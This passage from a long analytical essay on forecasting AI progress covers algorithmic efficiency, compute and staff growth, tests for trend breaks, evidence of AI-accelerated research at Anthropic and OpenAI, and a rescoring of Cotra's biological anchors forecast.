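| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% success, if γ falls as compute grows | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens at the slower rate, after the slowdown begins. The last row uses a curve that fits the two model families slightly better than a straight line. A small amount of flattening, barely detectable in the data, more than triples the delay for one-week tasks.

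Whitfill and colleagues also assume that efficiency growth adjusts immediately to slower compute growth. They argue that the adjustment takes only months while compute grows this fast, and slightly longer after a slowdown. The length of the adjustment depends on λ. If compute growth falls suddenly from 4.5 to 1.55 times a year, with r at 0.95, then under proportionality the doubling time of time horizon rises from 7 months to 24. With λ at 0.5, the transition equation gives a doubling time of 11 months just after the slowdown and 19 months three years later. The published delays are therefore probably somewhat too long, if nothing else in the model is wrong.

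Assuming that training and experiments take fixed shares of compute could cause an error in the same direction or the opposite one, depending on which grows faster. If training runs stay the same size and all the extra compute goes to experiments, effective compute grows more slowly than the model predicts. With training at a tenth of research compute and r at 0.95, it grows a little more than half as fast as predicted. This could matter for Anthropic, which trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP while its research spending rose several-fold.

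### What the compute model implies about efficiency

Rearranging the first equation gives an estimate of past efficiency growth:

g_A = g_Y/γ − g_C

Whitfill and colleagues used this to estimate a g_A of 1.27, or a gain of about 3.5 times a year. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.67 to 3.61, or yearly gains of 1.9 to 37 times. The central estimate is close to the threefold gain from older studies of training loss, but it also covers post-training, which lengthens the tasks that agents can complete.

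The estimate is sensitive to the period used to fit the time-horizon trend. METR (2026) re-estimated the trend in January with 228 tasks instead of 170. The doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, but it was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Using 131 days without changing γ or the growth of training compute would more than double the implied g_A, to between 2.5 and 3. Part of the change comes from the new tasks, though, because the older set gives 165 days for models since 2023.

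A changing doubling time also weakens the argument for proportionality, which started from constant growth in both series. If growth in time horizon sped up while growth in compute did not, either γ rose or something other than compute contributed. Anthropic's recent speed-up raises the same question, since METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. The speed-up could still fit the model if experimental compute grew faster. Future tests may be less clear. In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that such capabilities are getting harder to measure.

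OpenAI's spending projection has also changed, from a compute target of about $600 billion by 2030, given to investors in February 2026, to about $856 billion in a July presentation, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Some of the increase may come from a broader definition, because the July figure includes infrastructure. If both totals cover 2026 to 2030 and OpenAI spends $50 billion in 2026, its spending would then grow by an average factor of about 1.45 a year under the February total, or 1.6 under the July total. Either would be a sharp slowdown from the threefold increase planned for 2026.

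Growth in projected training costs slows even more. The Decoder reports that OpenAI expected to spend $32 billion on training in 2026, about $65 billion in 2027 and nearly $440 billion in total through 2030. If that total starts in 2026, training spending doubles in 2027 and then grows by only about 30 per cent a year. With chip performance per dollar improving 1.49 times a year, the growth rate of training compute would fall by about 40 per cent. The growth rate of time horizon would fall by the same percentage if it is proportional to that of compute.

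Even this path depends on outside funding. OpenAI expects about $840 billion of revenue over the five years, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports*. That is slightly less than the projected cost of compute and infrastructure alone.

### Slower growth in research staff

Labour growth may slow at a different time from compute growth, and for different reasons. In the notes behind a May 2025 forecast, Eli Lifland projected the two separately. Lifland estimated that the number of researchers at frontier companies, adjusted for quality, was growing by about 50 per cent a year. OpenAI and Anthropic were hiring faster than that, but many of the new employees worked on products or sales. Lifland projected that researcher growth would start to slow in 2028 and fall to 10 per cent a year over a few years, as companies reached the limits of investment.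 Both numbers are rough guesses. The 10 per cent figure draws on Claude's estimate of how fast mid-sized and large companies usually grow.

Lifland's starting rate for efficiency was also a judgement. Comparisons between models suggested a gain of about four times a year. Lifland then raised the exponential growth rate by a third, to 6.3 times a year, to allow for methods that help more at larger scale, and called the size of this adjustment highly uncertain.

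The notes contain no equation linking staff to efficiency, but the transition equation can link them. If compute has two thirds of the weight in research input and staff one third, and growth in experimental compute slows in line with Lifland's projection for training compute, from 4.5 to 1.55 times a year, then growth in research input falls from about 3.1 to 1.4 times a year. If compute and staff growth both slowed at once, efficiency growth would fall from 6.3 to 2.2 times a year after five years with λ at 0.5, or to 1.8 with λ at 1, and would keep falling toward 1.7 in both cases.

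If staff were the only research input, the same starting figures would imply an r of about 4.5, because efficiency grew much faster than the number of researchers. Five years after the slowdown, with λ at 0.5, efficiency would still be growing about threefold a year. Leaving out compute therefore makes the forecast too optimistic when compute growth also slows, as it does in Lifland's projection.

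METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses both labour and compute as inputs. In its model, the number of human researchers doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10 per cent a year. Compute grows by a factor of 2.6 a year until 2029, then by a factor of about 2, slowing gradually to 1.25 by 2058. At the midpoints of the assumed ranges, research output scales with labour to the power of about 0.21 and with compute to the power of about 0.69. Ignoring AI labour, the slowdown in hiring would reduce the long-run growth rate of efficiency by only about 16 per cent, and the initial drop in compute growth from 2.6 to about 2 would bring the total reduction to 38 per cent.

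METR's model has only eight parameters, but its results vary widely, from a 1,000-fold to a 10-million-fold gain in efficiency by 2035 in most simulations. The two parameters that change the results most are the difficulty exponent, which ranges from 0.3 to 1, and how quickly better AI automates research.

In some models, AI progress also determines investment. *GATE* (2025) describes Epoch AI's economic model, in which AI automates tasks and raises economic output, which pays for more compute and research. Adjustment costs limit how quickly companies can build up their stock of chips. Unlike the Direct Approach model, such a model can represent a boom in which the output from AI funds further investment, but it needs assumptions about wages, consumption and investment as well as algorithms.

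### Choosing a method

Extending a trend works well enough for a year or two, even if spending slows. In the worked example, a forecaster who ignored the slowdown would overstate efficiency by 15 to 26 per cent after one year. The starting rate matters much more, since assuming sixfold rather than threefold annual growth doubles the one-year forecast. The trend method also needs fewer parameters, and a forecaster without a good estimate of λ or β gains little from putting guesses into a more complicated equation.

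After five years, a forecast that ignores the slowdown overstates efficiency by a factor of 8 to 17. Forecasts that run past the late 2020s, when several forecasters expect spending growth to slow, should therefore connect efficiency to research input. So should forecasts of the effects of a compute limit or a fall in investment, because the trend method assumes that efficiency keeps growing at its past rate. The proportional rule of Whitfill and colleagues gives a convenient first estimate if compute is the bottleneck, but the transition equation is better when the timing of the slowdown matters.

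A reasonable check is to run both methods with research input growing at its past rate. They should give the same efficiency path until it approaches any ceiling. If they don't, the starting rate is inconsistent with the assumed inputs, and part of the forecast change the modeller attributes to a slowdown would occur even without one.

### Common errors

Forecasters can easily count post-training twice. The vision-based rate in the Direct Approach model leaves it out, so adding a separate allowance is reasonable, but the 3.5-fold estimate from time horizons and Epoch AI's sixfold estimate from benchmarks already include it. Multiplying either estimate by another two each year for post-training would make the forecast 32 times too high after five years. Forecasters can also count extra spending on reinforcement learning twice, once in training compute and again as an efficiency gain.

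Another mistake is to count the same slowdown twice by adding a ceiling to a curve that already includes it. OpenAI's spending projections presumably reflect the money and capacity the company expects to get, so bending them towards a spending limit would count those constraints again. For efficiency, a low ceiling and a positive β can both represent the same depletion of ideas. In the worked slowdown example with λ at 0.5, efficiency rises 215-fold in ten years. Adding a 100-fold ceiling because ideas are running out would reduce this to 88-fold. A ceiling belongs in the equation only if it represents a separate limit, and it should then usually be far above the range of the forecast.

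The opposite mistake is to leave out diminishing returns altogether. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that the group's earlier timelines model did this. That model was built for *AI 2027*, a scenario Lifland helped to write. In it, if AI doubled the pace of software research and kept it there, efficiency would grow twice as fast forever, which corresponds to β = 0 in the research production equation. Correcting this and lowering the estimates of how much early AI helps researchers together made the forecast date for superhuman coding about two years later. Slower growth in compute and labour added about a year, and so did including experimental compute as an input.

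Perhaps the easiest error to miss is letting research input keep growing after its funding has slowed. This happens when a forecaster lowers the projection for training compute but copies the efficiency trend from an earlier forecast. It can also happen within a single model if research staff and experimental compute are projected from separate trends not tied to the budget.

Comparing the assumed research input with what the budget could buy should reveal the problem. Research input that doubles every year rises 32-fold in five years, while a budget that grows by 10 per cent a year rises only 1.6-fold, so each dollar would have to buy about 20 times as much research. Cheaper chips could let each dollar spent on compute buy about seven times as much, but they wouldn't reduce salaries. AI systems that do researchers' work could make up some of the rest, but the forecaster would then need evidence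 that they are already doing so.

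## Testing for a change in trend when AI does part of the research

A forecast that extends a past rate of efficiency growth will go wrong if the rate has recently changed. By 2026 forecasters had good reason to suspect a change, because AI systems were doing some of the research that makes training more efficient. Forecasters need a way to tell a real change in trend from a few unusually good models, and then to judge whether the change will last.

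### How to test for a break

The usual method is to fit several curves to the older part of a record, use each one to predict the newer part, and compare the errors. Comparing how well the curves fit the data used to draw them isn't enough. As a commenter on the LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* points out, a line with a bend has more adjustable parameters than a straight line, so it always fits at least as well.

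Suppose a capability index scores 100, 105, 110, 115 and then 125 at six-month intervals. A straight line fitted to all five scores predicts 129 six months later. A line that bends at the fourth score fits all five exactly and predicts 135. If the sixth score is 135, the bent line was the better guess. If it is 130, the straight line was the better guess, and the 125 was probably a one-time jump, after which the index went back to gaining 5 points every six months.

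A forecaster who can't wait for new data can penalise the extra parts instead. The Bayesian information criterion gives each curve the score

n × ln(RSS/n) + p × ln n

where n is the number of observations, RSS is the sum of the squared errors and p is the number of fitted parameters. Lower is better. A bend adds two parameters, its date and the new slope. With 13 observations the penalty is 2 × ln 13, or 5.1, so the bend has to reduce the squared errors by about a third to be worth including.

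Searching for the date of the break makes false alarms more likely. Ten independent tests, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, would have a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one. A forecaster who tries ten dates faces a lower chance than that, because neighbouring dates share most of their data, but it is still well above 5 per cent. One remedy is to simulate many records with the same amount of noise and no break, search each for its best break, and count how often chance produces an improvement in fit as large as the one in the real record.

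### Capability sped up in 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies the hold-out test to four measures of capability: the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many benchmarks on one scale; the logarithm of METR's time horizon; an index of mathematics benchmarks; and an index based on WeirdML, a coding test. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. For the capabilities index, it started with data up to June 2024, predicted later scores, then added one observation and repeated this. It ranked the curves by their average error over the following six months, a period it had chosen in advance.

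Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Across those three, two straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, the fourth measure, a single straight line did best. That test allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, which may make it too unlike the tasks that developers train for. There was also only about a year of earlier data in which to detect a break.

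Epoch AI then left out observations to see whether a different curve would rank first. On each measure, several accelerating curves did about as well as the best one. The study is therefore good evidence of a speed-up, but it doesn't show whether growth shifted to a steeper straight line or is still accelerating.

The hold-out test doesn't remove all hindsight either. A forecaster in June 2024 could not have fitted a separate line to reasoning models, because OpenAI released the first, o1, that September. Epoch AI included this curve in 2026, after reasoning models had proved important. The boundary between reasoning models and other models is also blurred. According to another comment on the LessWrong post, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept up with o1 on software engineering, perhaps because Anthropic had already trained it with reinforcement learning.

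A simpler analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, dates the break in the capabilities index to April 2024, when the index's growth rate rose by 90 per cent, and the break in METR's time horizon to October 2024, when the horizon's growth rate rose by 40 per cent. April 2024 is five months before o1 was released, which suggests either that something else contributed or that the data aren't good enough to date the break very precisely.

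### Capability can speed up without efficiency

None of this shows that algorithmic efficiency was growing faster. Capability also rises faster if developers start expanding their training runs faster, or if models use more computation to answer each question. Epoch AI notes that answer-time computation, reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning all grew over the same few months, so its data can't separate their effects.

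OpenAI's o3 scores far above GPT-4o on Anthropic's capability index despite having almost the same pretraining loss. Part of the difference comes from better methods, and part comes from the extra computation o3 uses in reinforcement learning and in answering.

A forecaster needs to know how compute changed over the same period to attribute a speed-up to efficiency. For closed models, usually only the developer has that information.

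### METR's study of Anthropic

At Anthropic, METR saw records of algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount and the scores of unreleased models. Its team, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff, spent eleven weeks there, ending in late October 2026, and conducted about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes the list of records at length.

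Anthropic's scores on its own capability index grew 1.9 times as fast from October 2025 onward as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Such an interval usually leaves out uncertainty about the break date and the choice of data. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied its analysis, and was 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

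The estimate depends partly on models that the public has not seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had earlier estimated a speed-up of 1.7, and that METR attributed its own higher figure to the newer models. Including unreleased models shows progress sooner, but it can exaggerate a change in trend if the models are dated inconsistently. For example, if older models were dated by their release, four months after training, and the newest by the end of training, a year of data would contain 16 months of progress, and growth would look a third faster than it was.

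According to Infobae, METR also cautions that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any return to normal look like an acceleration, and that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check.

METR was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster. If that is right, progress in methods must have sped up by more than capability growth did. Epoch AI's earlier figures for frontier models allow a rough calculation. Capability rose by 0.55 units a year, of which compute contributed 0.25 and better methods 0.30. At 1.9 times that rate, capability would rise by 1.05 units a year. If compute still contributed 0.25, better methods would contribute 0.80, or 2.7 times as much as before. With the usual k, this converts to an efficiency gain of more than 100-fold a year.

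That number is too large to accept as it stands. It applies an industry-wide split to one company, and some of the improvement probably came from extra computation at answer time or from training on tasks like those in the index. It still shows how misleading it would be to use METR's 1.9 in a forecast to mean "efficiency grows 1.9 times as fast".

METR guessed, with great uncertainty, that the use of AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and thought that other causes had mattered a good deal in late 2025. Readers can't check this guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's conclusions. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team had some disagreements, and quotes Sam McCandlish's reply that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

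In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the best internal model gave a much higher estimate, saying that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. But even a true 12-fold gain could speed up the company only modestly. If labour has a third of the weight in research input and compute does not change, 12 times as much labour raises research input 2.3-fold. With a crowding exponent (λ) of 0.5, the pace of discovery rises only 1.5-fold.

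### OpenAI's losses

The other striking evidence of 2026 comes from pretraining alone. In November OpenAI published the losses of its models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two joined lines to these losses, leaving out OpenAI's newest internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

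Ordinary scaling would have produced the opposite pattern. Under a scaling law, the part of the loss that training can remove shrinks by a fixed proportion each time compute is multiplied by a given factor. If compute grows by the same factor each year, each year's fall in loss should be smaller than the last.

The sevenfold figure can still mislead, because the earlier slope averages two very different periods. Loss fell from 0.99 to 0.91 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which is about 0.08 in a year if GPT-3.5 dates from March 2022, as in Epoch AI's data. It then hardly moved for almost three years, up to GPT-5.2, as thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The recent fall is only about twice as fast as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. One plausible explanation is that OpenAI focused on reasoning models for a few years and then returned to pretraining.

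According to thezvi, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement. Thezvi doubts this but adds that OpenAI admits the sample of held-out data is small. A small sample makes each measured loss less precise, but every model is tested on the same text, so part of the error cancels out in comparisons between models.

A change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, could matter more. OpenAI adopted a new one between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the published losses may not correct for it. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model is just as good. If the new tokenizer needed 5 per cent fewer tokens for the same code, GPT-4o's loss, which IT之家 gives as about 0.904, would be 0.859 on the old basis, an improvement on GPT-4 that the graph doesn't show. This would raise the earlier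 slope to roughly 0.035 a year and reduce the sevenfold ratio to a little over four. OpenAI switched tokenizers almost two years before the break, so the change could exaggerate the acceleration but could not have created it.

Newer models might also have trained on more code that resembles OpenAI's, which would lower their loss on this sample without making them better in general. Microsoft's test of its MAI-2 Base model is some evidence against this. Using the same data and tokenizer, Microsoft reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

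OpenAI attributes the steep fall mostly to long-term investment in research and compute and less to automation, although it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. It published no compute figures with the losses, so outsiders can't tell how much of the fall came from larger runs and how much from greater efficiency.

| Measure | Date of break | Growth after the break, relative to before |
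|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | April 2024 | 1.9 times |
| METR time horizon | October 2024 | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's capability index | October 2025 | 1.9 times (1.5–2.8) |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | February 2026 | 7.1 times |

These dates are nearly two years apart, and only the last two fall in a period when AI did a substantial part of the research. Without AI helping with the research, the rise of reasoning models seems to have produced a speed-up as large as the one METR found at Anthropic.

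### Google DeepMind and the view from inside the companies

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, and the company's internal capability index had kept rising at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

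A few weeks later, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said in an interview that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains (reported by The News International in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Both statements can be true if the effect appeared only in the newest models, or if AI's help replaced some other source of growth without changing the total. The October statement deserves more weight for now because it refers to a measured trend.

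Figures on how well agents do research tasks lie somewhere between the two. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the estimated success rate of its agents rises from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The results vary a lot by type of work. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing the code that serves models to users.

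OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its headcount. With two thirds of the weight on compute and one third on staff, losing that much compute would cut research input by 21 per cent, and losing that many staff would cut it by 16 per cent. The agents would therefore add between 18 and 27 per cent to research input, far less than is needed to double the pace of discovery. Survey answers are a rough guide to productivity, but these are consistent with OpenAI's view that automation played the smaller part.

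Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using internal data from OpenAI and Google, that benchmarks exaggerate both the level and the growth of useful ability. Benchmark designers need tasks that a computer can mark, which excludes much of the messier work. Naam estimates that the length of real task that OpenAI's agents complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend implied. If that is right, AI labour will add to research input more slowly than the benchmark scores suggest.

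### When progress feeds back into research

Whether a speed-up continues depends on how strongly better AI raises research input. Take the extreme case first, in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each gain in efficiency lets the company run more or better AI researchers, so research input (R) grows in proportion to efficiency (A). Putting A in place of R in the research production equation gives

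g_A = θ × A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up as efficiency rises if λ is larger than the difficulty exponent β, and slows if λ is smaller, because the difficulty of finding ideas then grows faster than the number of AI researchers. The returns to research (r) are λ/β, so the threshold is r = 1. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before.

The table starts from an efficiency trend of threefold a year, with λ at 0.5.

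| r | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 7.1 months | 4.2 months | 2.2 months | 3.5 years |
| 1 | 7.6 months | 7.6 months | 7.6 months | 6.3 years |
| 0.7 | 8.2 months | 15 months | 31 months | 14.5 years |

The top and bottom rows use values of r that fit the same history, with and without counting the gains from larger training runs. The two rows barely differ over the first two doublings. With r at 1.6, the equation produces infinite efficiency in just under five years, so some limit must stop the process before then.

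AI does only part of the research today, so the condition for acceleration is stricter than if it did all of it. Suppose 1 per cent more efficiency raises research input by φ per cent. Growth then speeds up by itself only if φ × r exceeds 1. If experimental compute has two thirds of the weight in research input and stays fixed, and efficiency gains add only labour, φ can't exceed one third and r would have to be above 3. More efficient methods may also reduce the compute each experiment needs, which would raise φ, but experiments near the frontier get larger as the frontier advances.

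Feedback too weak to sustain itself can still raise the growth rate permanently, as long as people and chips keep being added from outside. If those other inputs make research input grow at the rate g_H, efficiency growth settles at

g_A = r × g_H / (1 − φ × r)

If r is 0.96, as estimated for OpenAI, and φ is one third, growth ends up about 1.5 times as fast as it would be without feedback. A φ × r of 0.5 is enough to double it. So a company can progress twice as fast because of AI, as METR thinks Anthropic may be doing, and still slow down when its budget stops growing.

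### What could stop the feedback

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a report for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulated the extreme case, starting when AI can do all of the research and holding the number of chips fixed. They drew three quantities at random: the initial speed-up from automation, the returns to research, and the distance to a limit that no algorithm can pass. They estimated about a 60 per cent chance of more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of more than ten years of progress in that time. A year of progress here means a year at the recent rate from compute and better methods together, so efficiency alone would have to make up for the missing growth in compute.

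Those probabilities depend heavily on guesses about r, and they apply only after full automation. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI still speeds up research mainly by assisting people. A shortage of compute for experiments would reduce both the initial speed-up and the returns to research. The evidence on how far AI labour can replace compute is mixed.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which nine economists published in July 2026, instead breaks the feedback into effects that researchers can estimate separately. According to a summary by two of them for METR, the most uncertain effect is how much a more capable model raises the rate of algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues had earlier found that 1 per cent more effective compute lengthens AI's time horizon by 0.45 per cent. If that is right and β is 0.5, each 1 per cent increase in time horizon has to raise the pace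 of algorithmic progress by more than 1.1 per cent to outweigh the growing difficulty of further progress, unless people and chips are added too.

The economists also consider what could make an acceleration fade. Developers could run short of data, compute for training, compute for running AI researchers, or experiments. AI might also become much better at research without becoming equally better at other work, or its gains might be confined to particular algorithms. The METR summary doesn't find overwhelming evidence for any of these, and it doesn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. But it also describes the paper's numerical estimates as very loose, so not ruling out such an acceleration is a fairly weak conclusion.

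METR's study of Anthropic found no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. METR's researchers said their view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as they received more detailed data, and they were not confident in it. Anthropic redacted the analysis.

### Three cases to keep in a forecast

A forecaster who needs numbers now should consider three cases. In the first, efficiency continues on its old trend, and the apparent break comes from benchmarks, dates or compute. In the second, efficiency grows faster for a while, then returns to its old growth rate from a higher level. In the third, AI labour keeps raising the growth rate. Suppose efficiency used to triple each year and, in the second and third cases, its growth rate doubled in the past year.

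| Case | Gain in the first year | Gain in the second year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 3-fold | 3-fold | 9-fold |
| One-time jump | 9-fold | 3-fold | 27-fold |
| Feedback, with growth rising further | 9-fold | 27-fold | 243-fold |

The jump and the feedback look identical after the first year, so we can't tell them apart by the size of a recent speed-up. Reporting the three paths with their weights is better than averaging them, because the average would mostly reflect the feedback case.

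The possibility of a one-time jump deserves more weight than it usually gets. Anthropic's scores rose sharply in early 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, and *Over eight months of progress in two* argues that this might be temporary if Anthropic had trained a larger model than its trend would suggest. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd notes that Mythos cost about five times as much to use and thinks a larger model is one of the likelier explanations, without ruling out feedback. Neither had Anthropic's compute figures, and Kaplan has since written that public estimates of them tend to be too high, which weakens this argument. The apple-picking model gives another reason to expect jumps, because in it each new generation of agents quickly uses up the improvements within its reach.

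A forecaster should move weight towards whichever case made new observations more likely. Suppose the feedback case has a weight of 20 per cent and the other two have 50 and 30 per cent. An observation that is three times as likely under feedback as under either of the other cases raises the weight on feedback to 43 per cent. Writing down each case's predictions beforehand prevents the forecaster from deciding afterwards that the favoured case had predicted the result.

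The losses of OpenAI's next models could soon help distinguish a one-time jump from feedback. The company has a model with a loss of about 0.76 and expects new transformative capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70. Loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months at the rate since February 2026, compared with almost three years at the earlier rate. If several new models stayed near 0.76, that would be evidence for a one-time jump. A quick fall to 0.70 would be evidence against it, but would support feedback only if OpenAI also showed that the models had not simply used much more compute.

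Evidence from several companies would help separate AI's contribution from one developer's good year. If Google DeepMind's index also starts rising faster, and METR's estimate for all developers rises from 1.4 towards Anthropic's 1.9, the no-break case becomes hard to defend. If agents also start succeeding at the research tasks they now mostly fail, φ is probably rising. But if speed-ups keep appearing only on tasks a computer can mark, a forecaster should give more weight to changes in training and less to faster research.

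A slowdown in budget growth would provide the most direct test. While staff, compute and AI labour all grow together, any of them could explain faster progress. If a company's hiring and experimental compute level off but its efficiency growth stays high or keeps rising for longer than the usual lag, AI labour is the most likely cause. If efficiency growth falls as budget growth slows, the feedback from AI labour was not strong enough to sustain itself.

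## Scoring past forecasts and stating uncertainty

The weights on these three cases are judgements, and earlier forecasts show how far off such judgements can be. The best-documented example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker. Cotra estimated when a developer could first afford to train transformative AI and put the median around 2050. Most dates now discussed fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s, as Alexander notes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Cotra's low estimate of algorithmic efficiency is one of the main reasons for the difference.

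### How Cotra combined the inputs

Cotra treated compute as the key bottleneck, as Epoch AI explains in a summary of the report. Transformative AI becomes affordable in the first year in which

S × H × A ≥ T

Here S is spending, H is operations per dollar and A is efficiency, as before, with 2020 as the base year. T is the compute that training would take with 2020 methods. Epoch AI later based its Direct Approach model on much the same condition.

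Nobody could measure T, so Cotra took a weighted average of six guesses from biology, called anchors. One sets the compute needed for training equal to the computation in a human lifetime, and another sets it equal to the computation in all of animal evolution. A third assumes a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. The other three start from the computing power of the brain and differ in how far ahead the model has to plan, from seconds to years. Cotra gave each anchor its own halving time for the compute required and its own ceiling on the total improvement.

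| Anchor | Weight | Median compute with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Halving time | Ceiling on efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 2 OOM |
| Brain, short horizon | 20% | 10³¹ | 3 years | 2 OOM |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 3 OOM |
| Brain, medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 3 OOM |
| Brain, long horizon | 15% | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 4 OOM |
| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 5 OOM |

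These halving times correspond to efficiency gains of only 1.2 to 1.4 times a year. Cotra wrote that algorithmic progress had received the least attention of the model's four main components. The estimate relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. Cotra lengthened this halving time for two reasons. Researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, but not for a transformative model that nobody has trained yet. Such a model might also require separate advances in vision, language and movement.

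The source implied a gain of 1.7 times a year, which Cotra's adjustment lowered to about 1.3. If the true gain was three times a year, the source accounts for about two thirds of the forecast's shortfall in the growth rate and the adjustment for one third. The source's figure may have been too low even for image recognition, where Epoch AI later estimated a gain of 2.5 times a year.

### Comparing the inputs with later data

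In 2023 Tom Davidson published a model that extended Cotra's by letting AI do part of the research. According to Alexander, this moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Two years later John Crox compared the inputs of such models with Epoch AI's data, and Alexander used the comparison to score both forecasts. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and chip prices. But they expected algorithmic efficiency to grow about 1.3 times a year, and in the data it grew 3 times a year. They expected effective compute to grow 3.6 times a year, and it grew 10.7 times.

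Alexander puts the gap between the models of 2020 and the target at about 12 orders of magnitude. Closing it takes about 22 years (12 / log₁₀ 3.6) if growth is 3.6 times a year, and about 12 years if growth is 10.7 times a year. Correcting one input at a time shows how much each contributed to the difference.

| | Physical compute, yearly growth | Efficiency, yearly growth | Effective compute, yearly growth | Years to cross 12 OOM |
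|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 2.8 times | 1.3 times | 3.6 times | 22 |
| Only compute corrected | 3.6 times | 1.3 times | 4.7 times | 18 |
| Only efficiency corrected | 2.8 times | 3.0 times | 8.3 times | 13 |
| Both corrected | 3.6 times | 3.0 times | 10.7 times | 12 |

The forecast's compute growth of 2.8 times is 3.6 divided by 1.3. It was too low partly because Cotra and Davidson ignored that training runs were getting longer. Twenty-two years from 2020 is 2042. Cotra's median is about a decade later because Cotra expected growth to slow after 2025.

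The size of the efficiency error depends on which figures the scorer uses. In Crox's own summary, effective compute grows by a factor of 2.5 in Davidson's model and about 12 in the data. On those figures, efficiency explains only a little over half of the shortfall in the growth rate, and physical compute explains the rest. The threefold "actual" rate is also an estimate. If efficiency grew sixfold a year instead, as Epoch AI's benchmark study suggests, crossing 12 orders of magnitude would take nine years.

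Alexander says that Davidson's model predicts artificial general intelligence in 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers. But Crox also estimated that the models of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks, and lowered the compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. Faster growth alone moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034, the lower compute requirement alone moved it to 2032, and both together moved it to late 2028. Crox calls the lower compute requirement the more debatable change.

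Davidson's efficiency error came mostly from underestimating investment growth. In the model's default settings, research input grew by about 18 per cent a year and the returns to research were 1.25, so efficiency grew by a factor of 1.18^1.25, or 1.23, a year. Crox kept the returns at 1.25 but had research input grow 2.4 times a year, which gives 2.4^1.25, or 3.0. Crox chose 2.4 to produce that result, so it isn't independent evidence. But OpenAI's staff and compute together grew about 3.2 times a year after ChatGPT, by Ho and Whitfill's weights, which makes fast growth in research input plausible. Davidson may have been roughly right about how much research achieves but underestimated how much of it companies would pay for.

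### Competing explanations of the error

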